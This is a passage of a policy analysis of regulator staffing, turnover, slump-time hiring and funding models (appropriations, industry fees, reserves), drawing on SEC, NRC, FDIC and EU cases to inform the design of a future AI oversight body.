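Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners fell from 15% in 2000 to 9% in 2001 and 6% in 2002. Hillman thought pay parity might be part of the reason, but noted that the decline might also reflect the state of the economy. The two explanations are hard to separate from SEC data alone because the crash and the pay law came close together.

Three other financial regulators serve as a rough control group because they went through the same slump without a new pay law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) had all been free to set their own pay since 1989. The table shows resignations from the federal government as a share of permanent staff, calculated from the agency tables in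 GAO's *Financial Regulators*.

| Fiscal year | SEC permanent staff | SEC resignation rate | OCC, OTS and NCUA combined | Agencies other than financial regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2,656 | 9.0% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| 1999 | 2,711 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 2,806 | 10.4% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 2001 | 2,914 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 2002 | 2,930 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2003 | 3,121 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
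| 2004 | 3,589 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 2005 | 3,727 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 2006 | 3,488 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

These rates are lower than the turnover figures GAO reported at the time because they cover all permanent staff, not just three professions, and exclude retirements, dismissals and moves to other agencies. Including those departures, total turnover at the SEC was 12.9% in 2000, 7.9% in 2001 and 5.1% in 2002, which is close to the pattern for the three professions. It was 5.2% in 2003. Hillman's figure of about 4% for that year dates from July, before the year was over, so it isn't evidence of a further improvement.

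The SEC's resignation rate fell by 67% between 2000 and 2003, and two-thirds of that fall had happened by the end of 2001, before the pay law passed. The rate at the three comparison agencies fell by 61% over the same period. Between 2001 and 2003, when the new pay scale took effect, the rate fell by 41% at the SEC and by 48% at the comparison agencies.

The pay law looks more effective when the change is measured in percentage points. Between 2001 and 2003, the SEC's rate fell by 0.6 points more than the comparison agencies' rate, which would mean about 18 fewer resignations a year. But the SEC started from a higher rate, which left more room for a drop. If a slump halves outside job offers for staff at every agency, the agency that normally loses the most people to industry will see the largest drop in points, whatever it pays.

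The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, also gained freedom over pay in 2002 but did not raise its base pay until 2003. Its resignation rate fell from 6.6% in 2000 to 2.6% in 2002, almost as steeply as the SEC's over the same two years. The CFTC had only about 500 staff, so a handful of people could change these figures, and some may have stayed because they expected a pay rise.

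Expectations of higher pay could also have reduced resignations at the SEC. The Senate passed a version of the pay bill in March 2001 and the House passed one in June. In March the SEC also got permission to increase the special pay rates it already used for attorneys, accountants and examiners. Its resignation rate fell by 44% in 2001, while the rate at the comparison agencies fell by 26%. If the SEC's rate had fallen only as much as theirs, about 55 more people would have resigned that year. Some of them may have been waiting for the new law, but it is at least as likely that SEC staff had received more job offers during the boom than staff at the other agencies, and lost more of them in the crash.

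The clearest evidence comes from the recovery. By 2006 the SEC's resignation rate was slightly higher than in 2001, although pay parity had been in force for four years. The rate was 57% of its 2000 level, compared with 54% for the comparison agencies. The SEC lost staff at about twice their rate in 2000 and again in 2006.

The resignation figures do not prove that pay parity failed. The comparison agencies employ mostly examiners and few lawyers (attorneys made up 28% of the SEC's permanent staff in 2000 and under 4% of the OCC's), so they faced a different job market. The SEC had also hired hundreds of new staff, who probably leave sooner than longer-serving employees, and Sarbanes-Oxley had increased private demand for people who understood its rules. Without parity, the SEC might have lost even more people in 2005 and 2006. SEC officials believed that the new pay scale helped them recruit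 staff as well as retain them, and the resignation figures do not measure recruitment.

The new scale also capped pay. In 2006 the average SEC attorney earned $124,379 in base pay, 98% of the maximum for the job, according to GAO. Many attorneys could therefore expect little further increase unless they became managers or the SEC raised the maximum. Staff had described a similar problem in 2001.

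The slump probably caused most of the fall in resignations, and any effect of pay parity on them was too small to see in these figures. Lucca and colleagues likewise found that fewer people left bank regulators in recessions. For an AI body, low turnover during a slump would therefore be weak evidence that its pay was adequate.

### Money that arrived after the failure

The SEC was short of experienced staff from at least 1998, and by 2001 its leaders were publicly calling the shortage a crisis. Yet it usually based its budget requests on the previous year's funding rather than on what the work required. A large budget increase came 14 months after Enron's bankruptcy, but a year later the SEC still had hundreds of vacancies. Recruits needed two years to become fully productive, so much of the new money would not have had its full effect until 2005 or 2006, when resignations were rising again.

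More staff might not have prevented the scandals. GAO did not establish that an experienced reviewer would have caught Enron, and meeting the SEC's own goal would still have left about two-thirds of annual reports without a full review each year. But more staff would have let the SEC respond faster. In 2003 it was still reviewing only 23% of companies, although Sarbanes-Oxley required it to review each one at least once every three years.

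Part of this pattern would probably recur with AI. If a serious AI incident led to new testing rules, companies would need people to run the tests and document the results, and governments would try to hire the same people to check them. The shortage could be worse than the SEC's because AI evaluation is such a small field. Matching the pay of other regulators would also help less than it did at the SEC if AI companies pay a larger premium over government salaries than law firms did. An AI body that had hired its evaluators before the incident would at least not have to compete for all of them afterwards.

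## What governments gain from hiring in a slump

In a slump, a public employer may attract more and better applicants, lose fewer staff, and hire people who stay after the economy recovers. The evidence for fewer departures is fairly strong, since bank regulators and the SEC both lost fewer people in slumps. Studies of teachers and police officers suggest that a slump also brings more and better applicants. The evidence that people hired in a slump stay after the recovery is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite.

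Governments get these benefits only if they can hire the people who apply. After the dot-com crash, US agencies received almost 19,000 applications for technology jobs at one online event but filled only 113 posts.

### Federal technology staff after the dot-com crash

In 2001 many people expected the US government to lose much of its IT workforce. The National Academy of Public Administration reported that nearly half of these staff would be eligible to retire by 2007. It concluded that low pay and slow hiring would drive others out and put off young recruits. Four years later, Route Fifty's *Workers stay put* reported that the exodus had not happened. Many experts credited the crash, which had persuaded older staff to delay retirement and pushed people who lost private jobs towards the government.

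Personnel figures partly support this. In fiscal 2001, 1.3% of federal IT staff quit and 1.9% retired, according to the CIO Council's *Workforce & Human Capital for IT Committee Update 2002* (2003), a report for the government's chief information officers. The government had projected retirements averaging 3.3% a year up to 2005. In a workforce of about 66,000, that means over 900 fewer people retired than the projected annual average.

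The slump probably does not explain all of it. The projection averaged five years in which the workforce was getting older, so we would expect the first year to fall below it. The government had also raised pay for junior and mid-level IT staff by 7% to 33% through special rates introduced in January 2001. And the workforce was settled to begin with, since only 4% of it was under 30 and staff in their twenties quit at a rate of 4.7%, about nine times the rate for those in their fifties. An AI body with a young staff could not count on losing only 1.3% a year, even in a slump.

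Agencies also lost people to each other. In fiscal 2001, 769 IT staff transferred within the government, almost as many as the 890 who quit. A former technology chief at the housing department told Route Fifty that many employees there had left for other agencies. The SEC lost hardly anyone to other financial regulators, but IT skills are useful in every department, and AI skills increasingly are too.

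Tom Davis, who chaired a congressional subcommittee, saw the crash as a chance to improve the government's workforce by hiring people from failed internet companies. In April 2002 the CIO Council and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, held an online job fair for 23 agencies. Its website received nearly 2.3 million hits and 18,832 applications for 270 jobs, about 70 per job. Online tests screened out half the applicants. The agencies made 136 offers and filled 113 jobs.

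The State Department did most of the hiring. It had run two similar events in 1999 and had prepared to follow up quickly. Two weeks after the fair, 100 volunteers helped it interview about 200 candidates, in person or by phone, and it made 82 offers that day. By early 2003 it had hired 106 people, according to the CIO Council, although Route Fifty later put the number at 60. If the Council's count is right, State filled 106 of its 173 advertised jobs, and the other 22 agencies filled 7 of their 97.

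Accounts differ on why the others hired so few people. John Palguta of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, said that many agencies simply did not have the budget. The CIO Council blamed poor teamwork between technology and personnel offices, and thought that agencies had struggled to predict their vacancies. Both explanations could be true. OPM produced lists of qualified candidates within 15 days, and each list was valid for 30 days. An agency that did not have an approved post and the money for it in that month missed its chance. (The SEC had the opposite problem a year later, with plenty of money and hundreds of posts that it could not fill quickly.)

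The CIO Council warned in its report that the slump had left the crisis "merely postponed, not averted," because the older staff would still retire and the economy would recover.

### Skills that stayed scarce

Some people warned in 2001 that the crash would not make skilled staff easy to find. In April the Information Technology Association of America, a trade association, used a survey to forecast that 425,358 IT jobs would go unfilled that year, about half the previous year's shortfall, according to Nextgov's *IT job front remains critical* (2001). GAO's *Human Capital* (2001), testimony to Congress that October, cited the same survey and added that employers in every sector, including the government, were still struggling to find highly skilled IT workers.

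ITAA's overall forecast was badly wrong. The association later found that employers had let go 528,000 more IT workers in 2001 than they had hired. Its forecast relied on what hiring managers expected to need, and managers can drop such plans quickly in a downturn.

The narrower warning about highly skilled people held up better. In early 2003 the CIO Council still listed project managers, solution architects and security specialists among the government's critical needs. That year OPM also let agencies hire IT security staff directly to speed up recruitment. This suggests that a large surplus of IT workers had not met the government's demand for particular skills. It doesn't prove that security specialists were scarce, because OPM can give this permission for either a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The Council similarly noted that problems in individual specialties didn't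 show up in figures for the whole IT workforce.

The crash also reduced the supply of future specialists. At George Washington University and the University of Maryland, the number of new students planning to study computer science fell by nearly half. The missing students would have graduated around 2006, well after the slump. A fall in AI hiring could likewise discourage students from studying AI and leave governments short of recruits in the next boom.

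### Whether slump recruits are better

State Department officials said the job fair had brought them the most skilled candidates of any major recruitment effort. But employers often praise their own recruits, so a better test would compare how people hired in good and bad times perform in the same job.

Nagler, Piopiunik and West (2019), in *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, studied about 32,600 teachers in Florida's public elementary schools. They estimated how much each teacher raised children's test scores in the years up to 2009, allowing for the children's earlier scores, their backgrounds, and the class and school. They then compared teachers who started their careers in a recession with those who started at other times, allowing for teaching experience.

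Teachers who started in a recession were more effective than other teachers by 0.11 standard deviations in maths and 0.05 in reading. These are standard deviations of teacher effectiveness, not of children's scores. A teacher who is one standard deviation more effective in maths raises a child's score by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the average recession recruit raises it by about 0.02 more than other teachers do.

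The average may hide a large gain, though, because most of these people would have become teachers anyway. If only one in ten did so because of the recession, those recruits would have to be about one standard deviation better than the teachers they displaced to account for the whole difference. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but the reasoning matters for a small AI body, which could benefit a lot from a few exceptional people who would otherwise have gone to a company.

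This is Bond and Glode's mechanism in reverse, where a fall in private pay draws the most able people towards public work. The larger effect in maths fits this explanation, because employers outside teaching pay more for numeracy than for literacy. Recessions in the years just before or after a teacher started made no difference.

The result has some weak points. Only eight of the 40 yearly cohorts started in a recession, and teachers who started from 1980 to 1982 were no better than average. The researchers also could not tell who had left teaching before 2001. If weak teachers hired in earlier recessions had left unusually fast, those who stayed would look better than the original recruits. However, the effect was larger for recent recessions, which left less time for such departures. It was also clearer for people who became teachers at 25 or later, and they resemble the career changers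 an AI body might hope to attract.

Saltiel and Tuttle (2023), in *Business Cycles and Police Hires*, found a similar pattern among Florida police officers hired from 1985 to 2015. They also had entry exam records, so they could study applicants as well as recruits. The table shows what changed with each extra percentage point of unemployment.

| Measure | Change for each extra point of unemployment |
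|---|---|
| People taking the entry exam | 62 more a year |
| Share passing at the first attempt | 0.6 percentage points higher |
| Officers hired | About 314 fewer a year |
| Complaints upheld against recruits in their first five years | 8% fewer |
| Disciplinary actions in the same period | 13% fewer |
| Recruits' chance of being fired in the same period | 5% lower |

More and better people applied, but police agencies hired fewer of them. Agencies with fewer jobs to fill can be more selective, which could explain some of the improvement in recruits. But Saltiel and Tuttle found no sign that agencies raised their standards. Even if agencies had turned away the worst prospects, this would explain only about 15% to 30% of the effect on misconduct. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better applicants.

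Starting pay for police officers did not change with the economy, so it became more attractive when private employers cut back. Job security probably helped too. Kopelman and Rosen (2014), in *Are Public Sector Jobs Recession-Proof*, found that public employees were less likely than private ones to lose their jobs, and that this advantage generally grew in recessions. An AI body that offers only term appointments would have less of this advantage.

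Far fewer people could switch at short notice to AI evaluation than to teaching or policing. In Florida, police training usually takes 20 to 30 weeks, and a college graduate can start teaching after passing one exam. Academic economists may be a closer comparison because, like AI researchers, they often choose between research and better-paid private work. Nagler and colleagues cite a study by Boehm and Watzinger, which found that economists who finished their doctorates in a recession were more productive in academia.

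Federal pay records also suggest, though less directly, that people hired in a slump are good recruits. In *Are Recessions Good for Government Hires*, Zhang and de Figueiredo (2018) used 24 years of data on US federal employees and found that those who joined in a recession earned significantly more than other recruits for a long time afterwards. Earlier research on private employees had not found this.

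More capable people would probably be promoted faster and so earn more, but higher pay can have other causes. An agency may hire for different occupations in a recession, some of which have better pay scales. It may also match recruits to jobs more closely when it has more applicants to choose from. Zhang and de Figueiredo examined both explanations. A recruit with more private experience might also start at a higher grade and keep that lead for years without doing better work. Federal pay depends heavily on grade and length of service, so an excellent evaluator and a competent one could easily earn the same.

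### Whether slump recruits stay

People who take a public job because they can't find a better one may leave when they can. Saltiel and Tuttle found that, after adjusting for current unemployment, police officers hired when unemployment was high were more likely to resign soon after joining, particularly in the second year after they were hired. Without that adjustment, they were about as likely to resign as other officers, because unemployment usually stays high for a while and they had few other jobs to go to.

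In Florida's schools, recession recruits left at roughly the same rate as other teachers. But among teachers who started during the study period, the recession recruits who left were better than the others who left, so the advantage of recession recruits shrank over time. Nagler and colleagues estimate that it would disappear after about 25 years, but warn that this depends heavily on how they modelled the decline. Even so, schools seem to have kept some of the benefit for many years.

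AI companies pay a much larger premium over public salaries than most employers of former teachers do, so an AI body would probably lose people hired in a slump faster than schools do. If evaluators take about two years to become fully productive, as SEC recruits did, a short slump might also end just as they become useful.

### Campaigns and actual hires

Mandelbaum and Zehavi (2014), in *Recession as a window of opportunity for public sector recruitment*, argue that deep downturns let governments choose from a wider and better pool of people. Their main example is an Israeli programme that recruited teachers after the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike the Florida comparison, a single programme cannot show whether teachers recruited in a slump teach better than others.

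In another Israeli scheme, the government and a teachers' union agreed in October 2022 that schools could hire maths and science specialists on personal contracts. Hundreds of people registered, but more than two years later the education ministry had hired none of them, according to Globes' *Teachers on personal contracts program yields zero results*. The scheme was meant to address a teacher shortage and had no direct link to tech layoffs, but a government that advertised to laid-off engineers could fail in the same way.

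The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 should have been a good test of whether governments can recruit from a shrinking industry, but good figures on the results are hard to find. A government can easily publish the number of applications. To judge a recruitment campaign, we would also need to know how many people started work, how many of them came from companies that were cutting jobs, and how many were still there a few years later. Even for the well-documented job fair of 2002, the CIO Council counted the people hired but not how long they stayed.

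Those layoffs are also an imperfect guide to an AI slump because they overlapped with the start of the AI boom, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Machine-learning specialists who lost their jobs probably had better prospects than most others who were laid off. A government could have recruited good web developers at the time and still been unable to hire AI researchers.

### Few openings for beginners, strong demand for specialists

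A profession's job market can be weak for beginners even while senior specialists are hard to hire. In the United States, jobs that AI can partly do seem to be moving in this direction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations.

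Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so graduates could struggle to find a first job. A likely reason is that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate can offer, but less good at replacing judgement that comes from years of practice. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on this kind of judgement.

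Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their figures do not prove that AI caused the pattern. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But the cause matters less for recruitment than the fact that many capable young people are having trouble starting their careers.

Forsythe (2021), in *Why Don't Firms Hire Young Workers During Recessions*, found that hiring falls faster for young workers than for experienced ones in a recession, because companies prefer experienced applicants when they have the choice. An AI body that waits for a slump to recruit might therefore get many more applications from beginners but few from the senior researchers it wants most.

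Governments also do not need to wait for a slump to recruit beginners. In late 2026 an AI body may be unable to match a company's offer to a senior researcher and still have many recent graduates to choose from. More graduates should be available than before, though they may not be cheaper to hire, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of jobs had fallen but base pay had not.

### Whether young mathematicians could become evaluators

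A government might try to recruit young mathematicians, for example. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70% of the 268 respondents had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters expected academic posts to become harder to get.

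The survey began as a questionnaire in one department and then spread, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also measures what people were thinking, not what they did. Someone less sure about an academic career may still stay in it, or prefer a bank or an AI company to the government.

Much of an evaluator's work would suit a mathematician, particularly writing test problems and checking a model's reasoning. Many of these researchers also know the current models well. About 17% of the respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. But DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research did not like using it. Some of them might not want to work with AI models all day, though others might welcome a job finding the models' faults.

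Most mathematicians would still have to learn a lot before they could do the whole job. Few know how to attack a model's safeguards or build scaffolding, and a mathematics degree is little help in judging whether a model's advice on a dangerous virus is sound. They could probably start by testing models' mathematical and scientific reasoning and checking other people's results, and move to harder work later.

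The main obstacle to hiring beginners in a slump is likely to be a shortage of people to train them. Much of the skill in testing AI models is learned by working alongside senior specialists, whom governments struggle to hire. A small unit that took on 20 trainees would lose a lot of time for its own tests. Training would be easier for a body that hires a few beginners every year than for one that hires a large group at the bottom of a slump.

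After two or three years of testing frontier models, a mathematician who once had few options would have skills that AI companies want, and could expect much better offers. If companies are hiring fewer beginners, governments still have a reason to train them, because otherwise there will be fewer experienced evaluators for anyone to hire later. But a government that keeps paying recruits as beginners after they are trained will probably lose many of them to industry.

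## Budgets, hiring freezes and ways to fund staff through a downturn

A slump makes skilled people easier to recruit, but it also tends to reduce the money for hiring them. Industry fees and savings can make up part of the shortfall, but they protect a regulator much less when the government wants to shrink it. In 2025, for example, several US agencies lost large numbers of staff even though the industries they oversee were not in a slump.

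### Why money runs short when applicants are plentiful

In a recession, governments collect less tax and spend more on benefits, so they look for quick savings. A hiring freeze is one of the quickest, because a ministry can stop filling vacancies without dismissing anybody. Florida's police agencies, for example, had more applicants when unemployment rose but hired fewer of them.

A hiring freeze saves money by leaving posts empty when people happen to leave, however important their work is. A two-year freeze would cut a unit of 36 people to about 33 at the 4% turnover rate estimated earlier for US bank regulators, or to about 27 at the 14% rate. Fewer people quit in a slump, so a freeze does more damage during a boom.

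A slump can also make an industry look less important. If companies stop announcing new projects, ministers may conclude that the regulator has less to do. This is reasonable for work that depends on new projects, such as reviewing plans for power stations, but not for overseeing AI models that people already use.

When a slump leads to budget cuts, most public bodies face similar pressure, few staff have better offers elsewhere, and money should return when the economy recovers. A new government, by contrast, can cut budgets in any economic conditions and can single out particular agencies. If it does so in a boom, the staff who leave find other jobs easily and are hard to get back. Savings can help an agency through a slump, but they are little use if the government does not want the agency to spend them.

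Budget limits and hiring freezes can overlap. The SEC froze its own hiring at the start of fiscal 2024 because of its funding, more than a year before President Trump ordered a government-wide freeze.

### Staff losses without a slump in 2025

Trump's freeze on civilian hiring began on 20 January 2025. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits and supervises banks, then withdrew job offers to more than 200 examiners. It had been trying to fix a known shortage of examiners. After three large banks failed in early 2023, its board had approved a substantial increase in examiner posts, according to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee.

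The FDIC already had the money for these posts. Its board had approved a $3 billion operating budget for 2025, enough for 6,876 staff, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC halts plan to hire new examiners* (2025). The FDIC gets its income from banks, not taxpayers. It traditionally operates independently of the White House but complied with the freeze, as PYMNTS's *FDIC and OCC Rescind Job Offers Amid Hiring Freeze* reports. The withdrawn offers equalled about 9% of the FDIC's 2,300 examiners, based on that article's figures.

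The FDIC later cut its workforce by 20%, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*. Its examiners had already completed 11% fewer examinations in 2024 than in 2022, while the number of problem banks rose by 55% to 68. The freeze stopped the FDIC from hiring the people who were supposed to reverse the drop in examinations, though it did not cause the drop.

GAO reported in March 2026 that the SEC lost 871 employees in fiscal 2025, or 18% of its workforce. Of these, 430 accepted early retirement or a payment to leave, 169 took "deferred resignation", which put them on paid leave until the end of September, and 272 left for other reasons. The SEC dismissed nobody in response to the president's orders. Those 272 were about 5.5% of the workforce, close to the SEC's total turnover rate in 2003, so the incentives to leave probably account for most of the unusual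 losses.

SEC staff who had worked there for 20 years or more took a disproportionate share of the buyouts, mainly because they were more likely to qualify for early retirement. In Bond and Glode's model, an industry boom instead draws away the most able regulators.

The losses were also uneven. The division that analyses economic risk lost 12% of its staff, while the one that oversees investment funds lost 24%, including experts in writing rules and in the main law on funds. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026) notes that this division's work includes private credit, which had been booming.

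GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees in May and June 2025. The sample was not representative, but 33 of them said that the people who left had unique knowledge or specialist expertise, and one described "single points of failure" in important areas. One supervisor's team had its target for reviewing company disclosures reduced by 20%. GAO spoke to the employees only a few months after the first departures, and eight of them thought the full effects had yet to appear. The SEC says it has enough staff and resources, according to ShareCafe.

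The SEC analysed its staff departures and the resulting skills gaps only after most of those leaving had gone. By July 2025 it had requested exemptions from the hiring freeze for just 18 posts. It also made 88 temporary promotions, each limited to 120 days, to cover critical work.

### The nuclear regulator and the reactors that nobody built

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, once hired heavily for a boom that soon faded. Congress introduced tax incentives for nuclear power in 2005. By 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 new reactors, and about a third of its staff with critical skills would be eligible to retire by 2010 (GAO 2007). From fiscal 2005 to 2010 its budget grew by about 59% and its workforce by about 27%, by GAO's figures. Staff numbers rose from about 3,100 to 3,976.

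The NRC's forecast of applications was nearly right. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that utilities had submitted 18 applications for 28 reactors by 2010. But construction started on only four of the reactors. The recession had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and shale gas had made gas-fired power cheaper. The Fukushima accident in 2011 then revived public fears about nuclear safety. An AI body that planned its staffing around the models and data centres companies had announced could make the same mistake, because companies might not build them all.

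The NRC started to shrink only in 2014, when it began a reorganisation called Project Aim. The delay was probably due in part to Fukushima, which gave the NRC a lot of extra safety work just as interest in new reactors was fading. Project Aim's report projected about 3,400 staff by 2020 (World Nuclear News, *US NRC could shrink by 10% in five years, says report*, 2015). The commissioners told the agency to plan for a limit of 3,600 by the end of fiscal 2016 (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2015). One commissioner, Kristine Svinicki, objected to calling this "rightsizing", saying that "we had prepared and staffed for an amount of work that didn't materialize" (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2016).

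By 2017 the NRC had cut 587 posts from its peak and was down to roughly 3,400, three years earlier than projected, according to GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017). GAO criticised the NRC for having no goals for staff numbers or skills beyond its two-year budget cycle, and no systematic record of what its employees could do. The NRC was therefore cutting posts without fully knowing which skills it would need or lose. It has since kept better records and started forecasting its workload five years ahead. Robertson (2025), in *Launch the Next Nuclear Corps for a More Flexible Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thinks longer forecasts are an odd response to an unpredictable industry and would prefer a group of staff on one-year terms.

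The NRC had only about 2,800 staff at the start of 2025, according to the non-profit Nuclear Innovation Alliance. By then, companies wanted to build reactors again, and the NRC expected 25 applications for small and advanced designs by 2029. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to license reactors faster and to cut staff outside licensing. A year later, one of its commissioners told senators that it had lost 510 employees and hired 59 in 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The 510 departures equal about 18% of its workforce at the start of 2025.

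The NRC's earlier cuts followed a fall in expected work, but the recent ones came during a revival in nuclear power. If the NRC wants to grow again, it may have to compete with reactor companies for staff. In the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*, Doug Robinson, who runs one of those companies, compared the NRC to the Texas oil and gas regulator, which constantly lost people to the industry.

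### How the NRC's fees worked in the bust

During the bust, the law required the NRC to recover about 90% of its budget from the industry, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017). The NRC charged by the hour for specific work, such as reviewing an application, and recovered most of its other costs through annual fees. Under this system, if applications fall sharply, the NRC earns less from hourly charges and has to recover the remaining costs from plants that are already running.

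This kept the NRC's income steady. GAO found that the NRC's budget and fees had declined little since 2010, although it was clear by 2011 that the expected growth had not arrived. The agency could therefore shrink gradually, but existing plants were helping to pay for staff it had hired to license new ones. Companies also found the bills hard to check, and GAO needed help from NRC staff to work out one important part of the calculation.

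Annual fees still provide most of the money the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects. For fiscal 2026, the NRC proposed to collect $819.7 million, including $630.3 million in annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). The final annual fee is about $5.55 million per operating reactor, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

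The same system would be riskier for an AI body because far fewer companies would share the cost. If five AI companies paid equally for a body that cost 50 million a year, each would owe 10 million. If two of them failed, the other three would owe almost 17 million each, probably at a time when they were also short of money.

Hourly fees can also be unfair to newcomers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) argues that the first companies to apply with a new type of reactor effectively pay the NRC to develop procedures and train staff, which also benefits later applicants. An AI company with a new kind of model could likewise pay for tests that its competitors later use. Congress has since cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors to less than half the normal one. Longstreth and colleagues would go further and pay for the NRC out of general government funds. That would help new companies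 but make the NRC's income depend more on the state of public finances.

### Yearly budgets and multi-year settlements

A body funded by yearly appropriations from a legislature does not depend on industry for its income, but in a slump it has to compete with everything else the government pays for. The money can also arrive late, as the SEC's 2003 increase did. Politicians can use the yearly vote to influence how a regulator works. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach to regulation. The NRC was already working on a new approach, and it replaced its oversight system in 2000.

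Charging industry fees does not free a regulator from the legislature's control if the legislature still sets its budget. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, the SEC charges fees on share sales to recover the cost of its yearly appropriation. The SEC's budget therefore does not rise or fall with market activity. If Congress approves too little, the SEC has to stop hiring, even though fees could have covered more staff.

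A multi-year settlement sets budgets for several years at once. Britain's 2025 Spending Review, for example, set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. Longer budgets make it easier to offer posts that last more than a year, and a short slump could be over before the next settlement. But the finance ministry still decides the total, and a body inside a department depends on its minister for a share.

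A government can also cut a multi-year budget before it ends. Britain's 2007 spending review had set budgets up to March 2011. In May 2010 a new coalition government, facing a large deficit after the financial crisis, cut £6.2 billion from that year's spending and froze civil service recruitment. Both the slump and the change of government contributed to those cuts.

### Fees on regulated companies

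The FDIC and the OCC set their own budgets and fund them by charging banks, without a yearly vote in Congress. This can let them hire during a downturn. The FDIC grew from about 4,500 staff at the end of 2007 to more than 8,000 three years later, because it could add people as banks failed. When its insurance fund ran out in 2009, it made banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

A regulator funded by fees instead of by Congress can become dependent on the companies that pay them. Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the income of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator. A body that got its income from three or four AI companies would be even more dependent on them, although fixing the fees in law could reduce the companies' influence.

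Drug makers pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees towards the review of new medicines. Congress renews the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it should review applications. The law sets a revenue target for each year, so if companies submit fewer applications, the FDA can raise the fee for each one. It can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum, which makes it harder to replace public money with industry money. A similar deal for AI testing could provide steady income, but deadlines agreed with the companies might discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected result.

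The European Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. Each year it estimates the next year's costs and divides them among the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, adjusting each share for the number of users. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its previous year's worldwide profit, according to Euronews (2025). A moderate slump would not reduce the Commission's income from these fees, because the total is based on the Commission's own costs. But the profit limit would work badly for AI companies, because one that spent everything it earned on data centres could have huge revenue but no profit, and would owe nothing.

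The Commission also can't save these fees for a bad year. It charged €58.2 million for 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). About half of the difference came from staff costs, mainly because 80 recruits started later than planned. The Commission has to put the €15.7 million surplus towards its 2027 costs, which will reduce future fees.

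Companies have challenged the fee decisions for every year since the system began. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first decisions against Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. It kept the decisions in force for up to a year after its judgments become final, to let the Commission correct the method. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission has appealed.

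By the end of March 2026, 11 cases were in progress. The newer ones also dispute the use of group-wide profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The lawsuits take up the Commission's time, but they have not yet interrupted its income, because every company paid its latest fee on time.

### Reserve funds

In 2010 Congress gave the SEC a reserve fund that it could spend without yearly approval. The SEC could add up to $50 million a year and hold up to $100 million. But the fund was too small to fund the SEC through a downturn. The Congressional Research Service puts the SEC's 2023 budget at about $2.2 billion, so a full reserve would have covered about 17 days of spending. The SEC often used the fund for technology projects.

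Congress abolished the fund in July 2025 and moved its remaining money to the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III* (2025). The fund had held $56 million the previous September. The same law cut the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw from the US central bank for fiscal 2025 from an estimated $823 million to $446 million. Congress had placed both sources of money outside the yearly budget process, but a later Congress could still change the law.

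Reserves give managers more freedom than a yearly budget does, which is also the main objection to them. Legislators have less say over how a body uses the money, and companies may reasonably ask why they should pay more than it costs to supervise them. A government that needs savings may also be tempted to take a large balance.

### Saving a levy for a slump

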